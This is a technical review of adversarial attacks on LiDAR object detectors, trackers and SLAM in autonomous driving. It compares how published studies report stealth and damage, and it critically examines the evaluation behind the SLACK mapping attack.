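How dangerous an error is depends on its direction as well as its size. A car 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. Several of these papers use a similar limit of 0.74 metres for motorways and a limit of 0.29 metres for ordinary roads. The randomly placed mirror caused an average error of 0.43 to 0.55 metres, which could be dangerous on an ordinary road if it was mostly sideways. In the worked example, the error in the estimated path exceeds 0.29 metres only about 8 metres after the mistake in direction.

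An ATE of several metres almost certainly means that the estimate left the lane, unless the error was mainly along the road. But the car may have been unsafe even if the ATE is small. If the estimated position is perfect for 99% of a drive and wrong by 5 metres for the remaining 1%, the ATE is only 0.5 metres. The largest sideways error and the time the estimate spent outside the lane would be more useful measures for driving.

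Errors along the road can also cause accidents, particularly at junctions. Unlike the other localisation studies, Tanaka and colleagues used the false position to control a simulated car. The software placed the car further ahead than it was. With an error of 4.9 metres, the car turned right too early and entered the opposing lane. With an error of 6.4 metres, it turned left onto the pavement, where it stopped because the obstacle detector had detected guardrails and plants. In both cases, the car also failed to stop at a traffic light because the software had placed it beyond the stop line.

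## Reporting stealth and effect together

Studies of object detectors and trackers often measure stealth as well as effect, unlike most of the localisation studies. They usually report the two in separate columns, such as accuracy under attack and the Chamfer distance (CD) from the original scan. The ranking of the attacks can depend on how a reader combines the columns.

### One table with two columns

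Gkillas and colleagues used their framework, LiDAR-SHIELD, to attack two object detectors on KITTI: SECOND, which divides space into small boxes called voxels, and PointPillars, which divides it into vertical columns. The attacks moved, removed or added points, each at three strengths. The 300 added points start at the positions of influential real points, and the limit sets how far the search may shift them. The table shows the mAP ratio (the share of its accuracy the detector kept), followed by the CD.

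| Attack | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Move points, up to 5 cm | 90.91% / 0.00403 | 33.02% / 0.00399 |
| Move points, up to 7 cm | 83.10% / 0.00703 | 19.56% / 0.00703 |
| Move points, up to 10 cm | 65.48% / 0.01247 | 10.59% / 0.01252 |
| Remove 0.5% of points | 83.15% / 0.00255 | 80.25% / 0.01247 |
| Remove 1.0% | 74.18% / 0.00649 | 62.07% / 0.03597 |
| Remove 1.5% | 67.98% / 0.01533 | 57.40% / 0.06159 |
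| Add 300 points, limit 0.3 m | 71.73% / 0.00083 | 87.85% / 0.00014 |
| Add 300 points, limit 0.5 m | 65.28% / 0.00195 | 75.83% / 0.00032 |
| Add 300 points, limit 0.7 m | 71.12% / 0.00703 | 76.76% / 0.00057 |

When the attack moved points, the CD was almost the same for both detectors, but at 10 centimetres SECOND kept about two thirds of its accuracy and PointPillars about a tenth. The trade-off between stealth and effect therefore depends on both the attack and the detector, and results for one detector are a poor guide to another.

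Gkillas and colleagues do not give the formula for the CD in LiDAR-SHIELD. Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, define theirs with squared distances. LiDAR-SHIELD probably uses squared distances too, because the two groups share several members and eight of the nine results it lists for SECOND in the CARLA simulator match the earlier paper's to within rounding. The CD values in the table, about 0.0125, also support this. If every point were 10 centimetres from its nearest neighbour in the other scan, the CD would be 0.02 with squared distances and 0.2 with plain ones.

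Squared distances also help explain why removing a few points can give a high CD. When the attack removed 1.5% of the points from PointPillars' scans, the CD was 0.0616, about five times the value for moving points by up to 10 centimetres. Only the removed points contribute, so their squared distances to the nearest remaining point average 0.0616 / 0.015, or about 4.1 square metres, which corresponds to a typical distance of 2 metres. Most points on a nearby wall or car have a neighbour within centimetres, so the attack probably deleted whole clusters or isolated points.

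Small differences between these CDs deserve little weight because some of the values may be copying errors. Three values recur to the last digit in unrelated tests. For example, 0.00703 appears for moving points by 7 centimetres and again for adding points to SECOND's scans with a limit of 0.7 metres, where a CD about half as large would fit the pattern in the other results.

### Holding one side fixed

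One way to combine the columns is to compare the damage from attacks that stay within the same stealth limit. At a CD limit of 0.002, the strongest attack on either detector adds points with a 0.5-metre limit. SECOND keeps 65% of its accuracy and PointPillars keeps 76%, so PointPillars looks more robust. Raising the CD limit to 0.01 changes nothing for SECOND, but an attack that moves points by 7 centimetres is now allowed and leaves PointPillars with 20% of its accuracy. A report that used only one of these CD limits would hide the reversal. The evaluator should therefore choose the limit before seeing the results and explain why an observer would miss changes below it.

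An evaluator can also set a level of damage and look for the smallest change that causes it. *Hi-ALPS* takes a similar approach, with a series of perturbation levels that are increasingly hard for a detector to withstand. Suppose an attack succeeds if the detector loses at least 30% of its accuracy. In the LiDAR-SHIELD table, the smallest CD that achieves this for SECOND is 0.00195 when adding points, 0.01247 when moving them and 0.01533 when removing them. For PointPillars, adding points never causes a 30% loss. Moving points causes a far larger loss even at 5 centimetres, the smallest limit in the test, so the smallest sufficient change is unknown.

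This approach can hide failures because an attack that never reaches the required damage has no distance to report. If the search for the smallest sufficient change fails on 40% of scans, the average distance describes only the easier 60%. Reporting the failure rate next to the distance partly fixes this. The evaluator can also report a median that treats the distance for every failed scan as larger than any successful one, which works as long as the search succeeds on more than half of the scans.

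### Curves over many budgets

Testing a range of budgets avoids having to choose one limit. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues did this for SECOND, using 3,000 scans from five minutes of simulated driving in one CARLA town. The table shows results for two of their three attacks.

| Move points: limit | CD | mAP ratio | Add 300 points: limit | CD | mAP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 0.00010 | 99.85% | 5 cm | 0.00005 | 98.82% |
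| 1 cm | 0.00025 | 98.77% | 10 cm | 0.00011 | 95.19% |
| 3 cm | 0.00182 | 93.28% | 30 cm | 0.00054 | 87.72% |
| 5 cm | 0.00466 | 89.07% | 50 cm | 0.00126 | 78.46% |
| 7 cm | 0.00842 | 82.79% | 70 cm | 0.00226 | 77.24% |
| 10 cm | 0.01533 | 73.20% | 100 cm | 0.00429 | 77.09% |

In the tests by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, adding points did more damage than moving them at every Chamfer distance (CD) that both attacks reached. At a CD of about 0.0045, for example, SECOND kept 77% of its accuracy when the attack added points and 89% when it moved them. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues conclude that adding points is less effective, which is true only of the two settings in their summary table. There, SECOND kept 73% of its accuracy when the attack moved points by up to 10 centimetres and 78% when it added points with a limit of 50 centimetres.

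The conclusion changes again if the horizontal axis shows the limit on displacement instead of the CD. With a limit of 10 centimetres, SECOND kept 95% of its accuracy when points were added and 73% when existing points were moved. Adding points looks better on the CD axis because averaging dilutes a local change, while the displacement limit doesn't account for how many points changed. Neither axis measures whether anybody would notice, so a more useful curve would plot the damage against the share of altered scans that a tamper detector catches at a fixed false alarm rate.

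The curves also show where extra budget adds little to the attack's effect. When the limit on added points doubled from 50 to 100 centimetres, the CD more than tripled, but the mAP ratio fell by only 1.4 percentage points. A paper that tested only the largest budget would make this attack look much less subtle than it needs to be.

### Attacks that no other attack beats

When there are many attacks, an evaluator can remove any attack that another one beats. One attack beats another if it does at least as well on both stealth and damage, and better on at least one. The remaining attacks form the Pareto front.

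For SECOND on KITTI, only two of the nine settings are unbeaten: adding points with limits of 0.3 and 0.5 metres. For PointPillars, five are unbeaten: the same two, and moving points at all three limits. Small differences can decide which settings are unbeaten. Moving points by up to 10 centimetres is beaten on SECOND because it left the detector with 65.48% of its accuracy, while adding points left it with 65.28%. Gkillas and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so a repeat might reverse the order.

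Being on the front is also weak evidence that an attack is good. The unaltered scan is always on the front because no attack can have a smaller distance, and the most damaging attack is always on it too, however obvious that attack is. The front doesn't show how much stealth an attacker should give up for more damage.

For example, Tian and colleagues ran six attacks on four trackers. Three attacks had full access to the tracker. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, PGD takes many small steps, and C&W searches for a change that is both small and damaging. The other three had no such access. GAUSS is a version of FGSM that moves points in random directions, and TAN uses a network trained in advance to generate changes. TAPG, the researchers' own method, computes its changes on a substitute tracker, P2B, and concentrates them on the target object.

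The table shows how much of its success score each tracker lost on KITTI cars, calculated from the scores before and after the attack.

| Attack | P2B | BAT | STNet | M2Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9% | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| PGD | 64% | 32% | 68% | 90% |
| C&W | 34% | 11% | 3% | 16% |
| GAUSS | 9% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| TAN | 39% | 41% | 20% | 43% |
| TAPG | 27% | 16% | 9% | 21% |

PGD did the most damage to every tracker except BAT, but its CD and Hausdorff distance (HD) were at least five times those of FGSM. TAN had the largest distances of the three attacks without access to the tracker. TAPG was less damaging than TAN but changed the scans less. Tian and colleagues call this an optimal balance, but they don't specify how much damage a given increase in distance is worth, and the claim depends on that. TAPG also minimises the CD during its search, so its fairly low CD is partly a result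 of its design.

Tian and colleagues also calculated the changes for FGSM, PGD and C&W on P2B and applied them to the other trackers, as with TAPG. The results for BAT, which had a success score of 63.29 without an attack, show how the front depends on the measure of stealth.

| Attack | Success score of BAT | CD | HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.53 | 5.18 | 0.09 |
| PGD | 36.99 | 49.56 | 0.63 |
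| C&W | 62.80 | 2.58 | 0.67 |
| GAUSS | 58.71 | 13.03 | 0.087 |
| TAPG | 53.33 | 6.39 | 0.19 |

When stealth is measured by CD, TAPG is both stealthier and stronger than GAUSS, and none of the other four attacks is outperformed on both stealth and strength. When stealth is measured by HD, no attack outperforms GAUSS on both, but FGSM and C&W are each outperformed on both by another attack. The random changes made by GAUSS therefore look pointless under CD but competitive under HD.

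The units of the CD column are also unclear. By the paper's formulas, the CD can be at most twice the HD, but in the table it is far larger. The values may still be comparable with each other, but not with those in other papers. The table also has only one strength per attack, so it can't show whether a weaker version of PGD would match TAPG at the same distance.

### Why victims differ

LiDAR-SHIELD and the simulation framework follow an earlier benchmark by Zhang, Hou and Yuan, *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, which reported the mAP ratio and CD for eight detectors on KITTI. The table shows its averages.

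| Attack | Average CD | Average mAP ratio | Range of mAP ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move points, up to 10 cm | 0.0127 | 47% | 7% to 80% |
| Remove 2% of points | 0.0291 | 63% | 48% to 68% |
| Add 164 points, limit 30 cm | 0.0004 | 82% | 64% to 93% |

Moving points appears to be the strongest attack on average, but the results differ widely between detectors. At a CD of about 0.0125, PointPillars kept 7% of its accuracy and Voxel-RCNN kept 80%. Voxel-RCNN, SECOND and Part-A² all kept more accuracy when the attack moved points than when it removed them.

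Zhang, Hou and Yuan traced PointPillars' weakness to the way it describes each point. The network receives the point's coordinates and the strength of its return, along with its offsets from the centre of its column and from the average position of the points there. When the researchers removed both sets of offsets, the detector kept 64% of its accuracy under the same 10-centimetre limit on how far the attack could move points. Changing the width of the columns made little difference. The trade-off between stealth and attack strength therefore depended heavily on which inputs the detector used.

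Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in a more recent benchmark, *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They tested two detectors that use columns and two that use voxels. On nuScenes, moving points reduced the average precision for cars of PointPillars, which uses columns, by 10%, while adding points reduced it by 85%. For CenterPoint, which uses voxels, moving points reduced it by 66% and adding points by 4%. PointPillars was the most robust of the four detectors when the attack moved points, although it had been the weakest of the eight in the earlier benchmark.

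The two benchmarks used different datasets and attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. The five criteria that Chandorkar and colleagues propose don't include stealth, so it is hard to tell whether their attacks changed the scans by similar amounts. Even so, the results are a reason to avoid general statements such as "detectors that use columns are vulnerable to small shifts".

Results also depend on the dataset. In the earlier benchmark, the detector PDV kept 62% of its accuracy on KITTI and 84% on Waymo when points moved by up to 10 centimetres. Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest that Waymo's higher resolution makes detectors more robust, but Chandorkar and colleagues argue that denser scans give an attacker more to manipulate. In their tests, moving points reduced CenterPoint's average precision for cars by 66% on nuScenes and by 91% on Waymo, which has denser scans.

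Segmentation networks may differ less. Gkillas and colleagues altered range images from SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point, under a limit of 6 on the combined change. LENet, CENet and FIDNet each lost about 28% of their mean intersection over union (mean IoU). Most of LENet's loss occurred at the smallest limit, 3, where its mean IoU fell from 64.7% to 50.1%. Tripling the limit to 9 lowered it only to 41.7%. The tests had no measure of stealth apart from these limits, so they show the attack's effect but not how easily the altered scans could be detected.

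### When a bigger change does less damage

An attack can become weaker when its budget grows, even though the larger budget still allows every change that the smaller one did. As the limit on added points grew, SECOND's mAP ratio on KITTI fell from 71.73% to 65.28%, then rose to 71.12%. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the larger limit let the search move the false points away from the places where they had the most influence. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found the same pattern and gave a similar explanation.

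An attacker who could shift points by 0.7 metres could also use the attack that worked at 0.5, so the recovery reflects a weakness in the search rather than extra robustness in the detector. Evaluators can account for this by plotting the best result found at any budget up to each limit, which for SECOND would be 65.28% at both 0.5 and 0.7 metres. They should also show the original results, because a large recovery suggests that the search needs improvement.

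Voxels can cause a similar problem. SECOND averages the points in each voxel, so an attack that moves points can push some into neighbouring voxels and disrupt the attack's calculated pattern. In one test by Zhang, Hou and Yuan, SECOND's accuracy rose by 3% when the attack moved points by up to 7 centimetres. Reversing every shift made accuracy fall by 14% instead. With voxels four times as wide and high, however, reversing the shifts weakened the attack. An evaluator who tried only the original direction would have concluded that SECOND was immune to shifts of this size.

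Other results show that an attack may do less damage than its budget allows, so a point on a trade-off curve shows only that the budget allows at least that much damage. Under the usual 10-centimetre limit, SECOND kept 71% of its accuracy when the changes were calculated for SECOND itself, and 50% when they were calculated for another detector, PointRCNN. In Gkillas and colleagues' tests of LENet with a limit of 0.3 per cell, a white-box attack reduced mean IoU from 64.7% to 38.3%, and a black-box attack reduced it to 19.5%. These results don't support their description of white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk.

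The placement of a change can matter more than its size. Chandorkar and colleagues divided the points on each object into an inner and an outer group of roughly equal size. Removing inner points did significantly more damage than removing outer ones, although both removals would count equally against a limit on the number of points. In most cases, moving or adding points was similarly effective in either group.

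According to *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), changes calculated for a point cloud often do less damage after the software converts the scan to a range image for the network, because the conversion rounds and distorts them. The conversion does not affect the CD between the original and changed point clouds.

### Counting the scans where both happen

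Even a complete curve can mislead if it combines separate averages. Suppose an attack does the intended damage in 80% of scans, and 70% of the altered scans pass a tamper detector. A reader might assume that the attack usually achieves both, but the two figures don't show how often the same scan does damage and escapes detection. If e is the share of scans with damage, s the share that pass and j the share where both happen, then:

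max(0, e + s − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(e, s)

In this case, j is between 50% and 70%. The table shows three ways in which 100 scans could produce the same two averages.

| Invented results for 100 altered scans | Damage, not caught | Damage, caught | No damage, not caught | No damage, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Most overlap | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

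The range can be much wider. If an attack does damage in 50% of scans and 50% pass the detector, the share that do both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Reported separately, the two rates could look reasonably good even if no scan did both.

Multiplying the two averages gives the correct joint share only if damage and detection are independent, which is unlikely. The scans that an attack changes most are probably the ones where it does damage and also the ones that the tamper detector catches, which would push the joint share towards its lower limit. A false car with a realistic shape might have the opposite effect, because the object detector could report it as a car while the tamper detector misses it.

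Average distances have the same problem. Suppose an attack on PointPillars moves points by up to 10 centimetres in half of the scans and leaves the rest unchanged. Its average CD would be about 0.006, lower than the 0.007 for an attack that moves points by up to 7 centimetres in every scan. But every scan where it did damage would have a CD of about 0.0125.

Evaluators should therefore record both outcomes for every scan and report the joint share:

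j = (1/N) Σ eᵢsᵢ

Here N is the number of altered scans, eᵢ is 1 if the attack did the intended damage in scan i and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is 1 if the observer failed to notice the change and 0 otherwise.

An attack's measured success rate depends on which missed objects are counted. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects that the detector already missed in the unaltered scan, because counting them would attribute the detector's own mistakes to the attack. If a detector misses the target car in 20 of 200 genuine scans and an attack hides it in 108 of the other 180, the success rate is 60%. Counting the 20 original misses as successes would raise it to 128 of 200, or 64%.

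Chandorkar and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the detector still classifies the object correctly but with confidence below 0.15. Raising that threshold to 0.25 increased the average success rates of four attacks by about 4 to 6 percentage points. An evaluator should choose the threshold the driving software uses to discard objects.

With several observers, the joint share should count only damaging scans that go undetected by all of them. If 80% of scans do damage, 70% pass a tamper detector and 90% pass a human reviewer, the share that does all three could be as low as 40%. Publishing the outcomes for each scan would let readers calculate the joint share for whichever observers they care about.

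The joint share can also replace the two separate curves. An attack rarely does damage at low strength, and the observer usually catches it at high strength, so the joint share will often peak in between. The peak estimates the best that this attack can do against this victim and observer. If the evaluator uses the same scans to choose the strength and report its joint share, the figure will tend to be too high because the choice partly reflects luck. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the strength on one set of scans and measuring the joint share on another.

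Evaluators should assess each attack on tracking or mapping as a whole instead of scan by scan, because the damage builds up over time. The timing of the first alarm also matters. If a car's estimated position leaves the lane after three seconds, an alarm at five seconds is too late to prevent the error, but an alarm at one second may leave the car time to slow down or switch to other sensors. An evaluator could count an attack as a joint success only if the position error exceeds a stated limit before the first alarm, and report the number of seconds between the two.

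## A published assessment examined: the SLACK attack on mapping

Most studies of attacks on localisation measure only the damage. This section examines SLACK in detail because Kumar and colleagues also report how accurately their network rebuilds a scan, how noisy the altered scans are and how many points in those scans look like traffic. They presented the attack at an IEEE image-processing workshop in 2024 and released the current version of the paper in April 2025.

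SLACK assumes an attacker with full access to the sensor and to the software that prepares its scans, for example through a compromised update. Such an attacker can change any range measurement, so the hardware limits on spoofing do not apply.

### What SLACK does to a scan

SLACK is built around an autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the scan from them. Kumar and colleagues first train it to reproduce ordinary scans. They then adjust it to add points that resemble traffic to a scan of an empty street. This step uses pairs of CARLA scans from the same place, with and without moving objects. KITTI has no such pairs, so they adapt the CARLA training to KITTI.

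The paper's training objectives don't include the noise score (LQI) or the error in the vehicle's path. Leaving them out makes the evaluation more credible, but any damage to SLAM is then a side effect of adding traffic-like points. The training described in the paper doesn't measure where SLAM is vulnerable, although Kumar and colleagues describe the false points as strategically placed to disrupt navigation.

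### Errors from rebuilding the scan

Rebuilding a scan leaves small errors that could reveal the attack. The table shows the Chamfer distance (CD) and Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) between ordinary scans and their rebuilt versions. ARD-16 is a dataset that a slow-moving ground vehicle recorded with a 16-beam sensor.

| Dataset | SLACK's autoencoder, CD / EMD | Best result from four older networks, CD / EMD |
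|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.57 / 130 | 0.65 / 141 |
| CARLA | 0.93 / 126 | 1.52 / 157 |
| ARD-16 | 0.30 / 63.3 | 0.33 / 63.8 |

SLACK's autoencoder is the most accurate on all three datasets, although its lead is much smaller on KITTI than on CARLA. These results are for scans without an attack. The paper gives no distance between an attacked scan and its original.

The values also do not show how far a typical point moved. An average movement of 130 metres per point is impossible, because the sensor's range is only about 120 metres, so the EMD must be a total. *DSLR*, the source of the CARLA and ARD-16 data, uses range images of 40 by 512 cells. If SLACK does too, a total of 130 metres is about 6 millimetres per point, well below the sensor's stated error of 2 centimetres. Such accuracy is hard to believe for a network that, in *DSLR*, compresses each scan to 160 numbers. The researchers may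 have rescaled the coordinates or compared only a sample of the points. We can therefore use the table to rank the autoencoders, but not to judge whether a rebuilt wall would look unusually rough.

The grid also limits the number of points in a scan. An image of 40 by 512 cells holds at most 20,480 points, while a KITTI scan has about 100,000. If the altered scans kept that resolution, a program could identify every one of them by counting points. The paper's main text does not state the grid size or whether the scans had their full number of points in the tests.

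Reconstruction errors may be easier to see in some places than in others. The autoencoder in *DSLR*, which builds on the same earlier design as SLACK's, did poorly at turns and junctions, where it produced thick edges instead of sharp ones. It also did worse in areas unlike those in its training data. Kumar and colleagues changed the design to reproduce moving objects more precisely, so SLACK's autoencoder may do better.

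### How many points SLACK changes

Kumar and colleagues report the share of injected points for each recording in a column marked as a percentage. On KITTI, most values are close to 0.07. If these are percentages, the attack adds about 70 points to a scan of 100,000, which is about a third of the points on an average KITTI pedestrian. If they are fractions, it adds about 7,000 points, or about as many as on 15 average cars.

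The caption of the paper's first figure, which shows a damaged CARLA map, gives a share of 0.8%. The results table lists 0.089 and 0.088 for the two CARLA recordings, which would be about 0.09% if they are percentages or 9% if they are fractions, and neither matches 0.8%. Kumar's thesis repeats the 0.8%, and the caption of its results table states only that the share depends on the recording and the model.

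It is also unclear which points count as injected, because the network changes every range slightly and the paper's main text does not give a minimum change for counting a point. An observer might dismiss 70 unusual points as clutter but would be much less likely to overlook 7,000.

### Noise and added traffic

The table gives the LQI and Dynamic Segmentation Ratio (DSR) of SLACK and of six existing networks that Kumar and colleagues adapted to add points. They want a low LQI and a high DSR. One of these networks, CP3, was designed to complete partial point clouds, and three others come from work by Caccia and colleagues on generating LiDAR scans.

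| Method | KITTI, LQI / DSR | CARLA, LQI / DSR |
|---|---|---|
| CP3 | 0.52 / 0.16 | 1.54 / 0.31 |
| SLACK | 1.97 / 0.48 | 3.73 / 0.51 |
| Caccia, plain autoencoder | 3.28 / 0.44 | 3.93 / 0.47 |
| DSLR | 3.32 / 0.43 | 4.41 / 0.48 |
| Caccia, variational autoencoder | 3.40 / 0.44 | 4.32 / 0.49 |
| Caccia, adversarial network | 3.84 / 0.43 | 5.47 / 0.50 |
| Achlioptas and colleagues | 5.95 / 0.48 | 7.64 / 0.62 |

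On KITTI, SLACK ties for the highest DSR, with a third of the noise score of the other method that reached it. Only CP3 has a lower LQI, and Kumar and colleagues reject it because its DSR is too low. They don't say how high the DSR needs to be, so the reader has to accept that CP3's 0.16 is too low and SLACK's 0.48 is high enough. On CARLA, SLACK's LQI is only 5% lower than that of the plain autoencoder.

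The DSR values are hard to reconcile with the number of injected points. If 0.48 is a fraction, the classifier labelled almost half of each altered scan as dynamic, although movable objects make up at most about 10% of the points in the KITTI recordings that *DSLR* lists. Adding 7,000 false points to a scan of 100,000 that is already 10% dynamic would raise the true share to less than 17%. The classifier would have to mislabel more than a third of the static points to reach 48%. If 0.48 is a percentage instead, the altered scans have a smaller dynamic share than the average for any of those recordings, which would suggest that the attack removed traffic.

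One possible explanation is that the classifier makes many mistakes on any scan a network has rebuilt. This would be consistent with four of the six adapted networks having almost the same DSR on KITTI, 0.43 or 0.44. If a scan rebuilt by SLACK's autoencoder without an attack also scored 0.44, the attack would have added only 0.04 to reach 0.48. The paper gives no DSR for rebuilt scans without an attack, so it is not possible to tell from the table how much of the 0.48 comes from false traffic.

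The SLACK paper gives no LQI for untouched scans, so the closest reference is the score of about 1.12 that *DSLR* reports for the KITTI scans with traffic removed. SLACK's 1.97 is higher, but the two papers' scores may not be comparable, because the older networks score roughly two to three times as high in the SLACK paper as in *DSLR*. Adapting those networks to add points may have made their output noisier, or Kumar and colleagues may have retrained the scoring network.

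On ARD-16, SLACK had the worst LQI of the four networks tested, at 0.68, while the others ranged from 0.43 to 0.61. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not work well on this dataset and suggest that a 16-beam sensor records too few points on moving objects for the network to learn from. Yet their autoencoder had the lowest CD and EMD on the same dataset, so a network that rebuilds ordinary scans accurately can still have a poor noise score after the attack.

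### The comparison with random changes

To measure the damage, Kumar and colleagues ran Cartographer, Google's SLAM program, on the altered scans. They compared SLACK with two random alterations, one that removes points and one that adds noise to them. To keep the comparison fair, they required the randomly altered scans to have a LiDAR quality at least as good as SLACK's and at least as many altered points. The noise also had to be as large as SLACK's changes.

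The comparison with a random change of equal size is the best feature of the evaluation, since most of the other localisation studies don't include one. The quality rule also prevents a random change from looking damaging simply because it ruins the scan.

However, the paper gives no LQI for the random alterations, so readers cannot check whether they met the rule. According to the results table's caption, SLACK maintained better quality than the random alterations, which would break the rule.

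The table shows the Absolute Trajectory Error (ATE) in metres for the ten KITTI sequences (recordings). The last column shows how the SLACK attack changed the Relative Pose Error (RPE) compared with the unattacked drive.

| Sequence | No attack | Random removal | Random noise | SLACK | RPE, no attack → SLACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.97 | 25.92 | 25.26 | 31.68 | 1.12 → 1.10 |
| 1 | 415.71 | 600.60 | 342.29 | 665.67 | 2.32 → 3.03 |
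| 2 | 139.37 | 153.00 | 166.40 | 167.19 | 1.76 → 1.73 |
| 4 | 103.10 | 87.92 | 108.48 | 108.60 | 2.57 → 3.71 |
| 5 | 7.65 | 7.24 | 13.26 | 40.46 | 1.22 → 1.25 |
| 6 | 5.29 | 127.57 | 144.34 | 142.53 | 1.64 → 2.42 |
| 7 | 4.15 | 5.17 | 6.29 | 6.55 | 1.05 → 1.04 |
| 8 | 196.48 | 196.96 | 191.61 | 194.59 | 13.30 → 13.00 |
| 9 | 11.94 | 12.24 | 31.03 | 221.66 | 1.77 → 1.49 |
| 10 | 6.52 | 5.08 | 48.60 | 108.98 | 1.37 → 1.16 |

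SLACK has the highest ATE of the three alterations in eight of the ten sequences. If all three were equally damaging and the sequences were independent, this would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. The evidence comes mainly from sequences 5, 9 and 10, where SLACK's error is two to seven times that of the more damaging random alteration. In sequences 2, 4 and 7, its lead is under 5%.

SLACK also caused the largest errors in both CARLA recordings, raising the ATE from 0.51 to 3.33 metres in one and from 0.39 to 1.38 metres in the other. In the first recording, though, removing random points raised the ATE to 2.69 metres, an increase about three quarters as large as SLACK's.

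### Errors before the attack

In sequences 1, 2, 4 and 8, the ATE was over 100 metres even without an attack. The localisation system was already lost, so the attack can hardly be said to have misled it. *DSLR* also ran Cartographer on unaltered KITTI scans and reported much lower errors in most sequences. Its ATE was 40 metres in sequence 1, 38 metres in sequence 2 and 0.57 metres in sequence 4, where Kumar and colleagues had 103 metres before the attack.

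The program's settings may account for some of the difference. In a CARLA test with moving traffic, *DSLR* reports an ATE of 30.6 metres with loop closure on and 6.15 metres after the researchers tuned the settings. Without traffic, the error was 11.4 metres before tuning and 4.07 metres after. The larger error with traffic before tuning suggests why false traffic might confuse SLAM. Traffic made much less difference after tuning, so SLACK might do less damage to a well-tuned system.

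Without the four sequences that started above 100 metres, SLACK comes first in five of the remaining six. That is still better than chance would normally produce, but the sample is small and the paper does not report repeated runs. Results in *DSLR* suggest that Cartographer's error can change a lot after a minor change to the scans. In sequence 2, where under 3% of the points lay on movable objects, deleting those points reduced the ATE from 38 to 12 metres when the researchers used the true labels, but raised it to 49 metres when they used a network's labels.

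Sequence 6 is probably an example of this instability. Removing random points increased its ATE from 5 to 128 metres, although the attack changed at most 8% of the points. In *DSLR*'s tests on a simulated recording, losing about half of the static points only doubled the error. Cartographer may have failed at one critical moment in sequence 6, for example by missing a loop closure, and might not fail there again. Running each condition 20 times would show whether the large errors in sequences 5, 9 and 10 are typical.

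The RPE is little help in judging the attack's effect. In six of the ten sequences it is lower with the attack than without it, including sequence 9, where the ATE rose by a factor of almost 19. A few large mistakes in direction could produce a high ATE with a low RPE, but the RPE may also be insensitive here. In *DSLR*, five ways of preparing the scans for sequence 0 all produced an RPE of 1.217, while the ATE varied between 7 and 12 metres. A constant error, such as a mismatch between the coordinate systems of the two paths, might account for most of the RPE. Kumar's thesis gives priority to the ATE because the ATE measures the accuracy of the whole path.

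The results only partly support the suggestion that loop closures protect against the attack. Kumar and colleagues describe sequences 2 and 8, which have several closures, as unaffected. But SLACK raised the error by 28 metres in sequence 2 and by less than 6 metres in sequence 4, which has at most one closure.

### Whether the position of the false points matters

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the location of the injected points matters more than their number. Their comparison does not isolate location, because the random alterations leave the rest of the scan unchanged, while SLACK rebuilds the whole scan. Some of SLACK's extra damage could come from the rebuilding.

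*DSLR* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It added increasing amounts of noise to CARLA scans, and the ATE rose steeply until the CD reached about 2, then levelled off. SLACK's autoencoder has a CD of 0.93 on CARLA, within the range where the error was still rising. SLACK's results need another row, for scans that the autoencoder rebuilt without an attack. If their ATE were close to that of the original scans, the false points would be the likely cause of the damage.

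The shape of the false points could matter too. SLACK is designed to add points that look like objects, while the random alterations affect isolated points, which scan matching may largely average out. Placing realistic objects at random positions would be a better test of whether location matters.

The adapted networks also rebuild the scan, so testing them could have helped to separate these effects. Kumar and colleagues left them out of the SLAM tests, arguing that the networks' LQI was inadequate and that an observer could identify their output. That reasoning does not apply to CP3, whose LQI was much better than SLACK's.

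### The claim that nobody could identify the scan

Kumar and colleagues base their claim that an attacked scan is "impossible to identify" on a video. They describe the attacked scan in a still picture only as "very difficult to distinguish" from the original. The paper's main text describes no test with a tamper detector. The thesis lists further experiments that remove parts of the system to measure what each contributes, but the titles of its tables and figures do not mention a detector test or a human study.

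The LQI results do not fill this gap because they compare SLACK's scans only with scans altered by other networks. SLACK's scans could be less noisy than those from every other method except CP3 and still be easy to detect.

The claim also concerns only the scan. The paper's first figure shows that the attack visibly damaged the map, so an engineer who checked the map might notice the attack without examining the scans. In sequence 9, the estimated path was off by more than 200 metres. A system that compared its path with satellite navigation or the car's motion sensors would probably detect an error of that size, although the paper does not test this.

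Readers also cannot tell whether the most damaging scans were the least noticeable. The paper reports a single LQI and a single DSR for all of KITTI, but a separate ATE for each sequence. The scans in sequences 9 and 10 might be much noisier than the average of 1.97, particularly in sequence 10, where the reported share of injected points was twice that in most other sequences.

The claim "impossible to identify" is therefore much stronger than the evidence supports. Kumar and colleagues could test part of it without changing the attack by running their two scoring networks on the original scans and reporting the results for each sequence.
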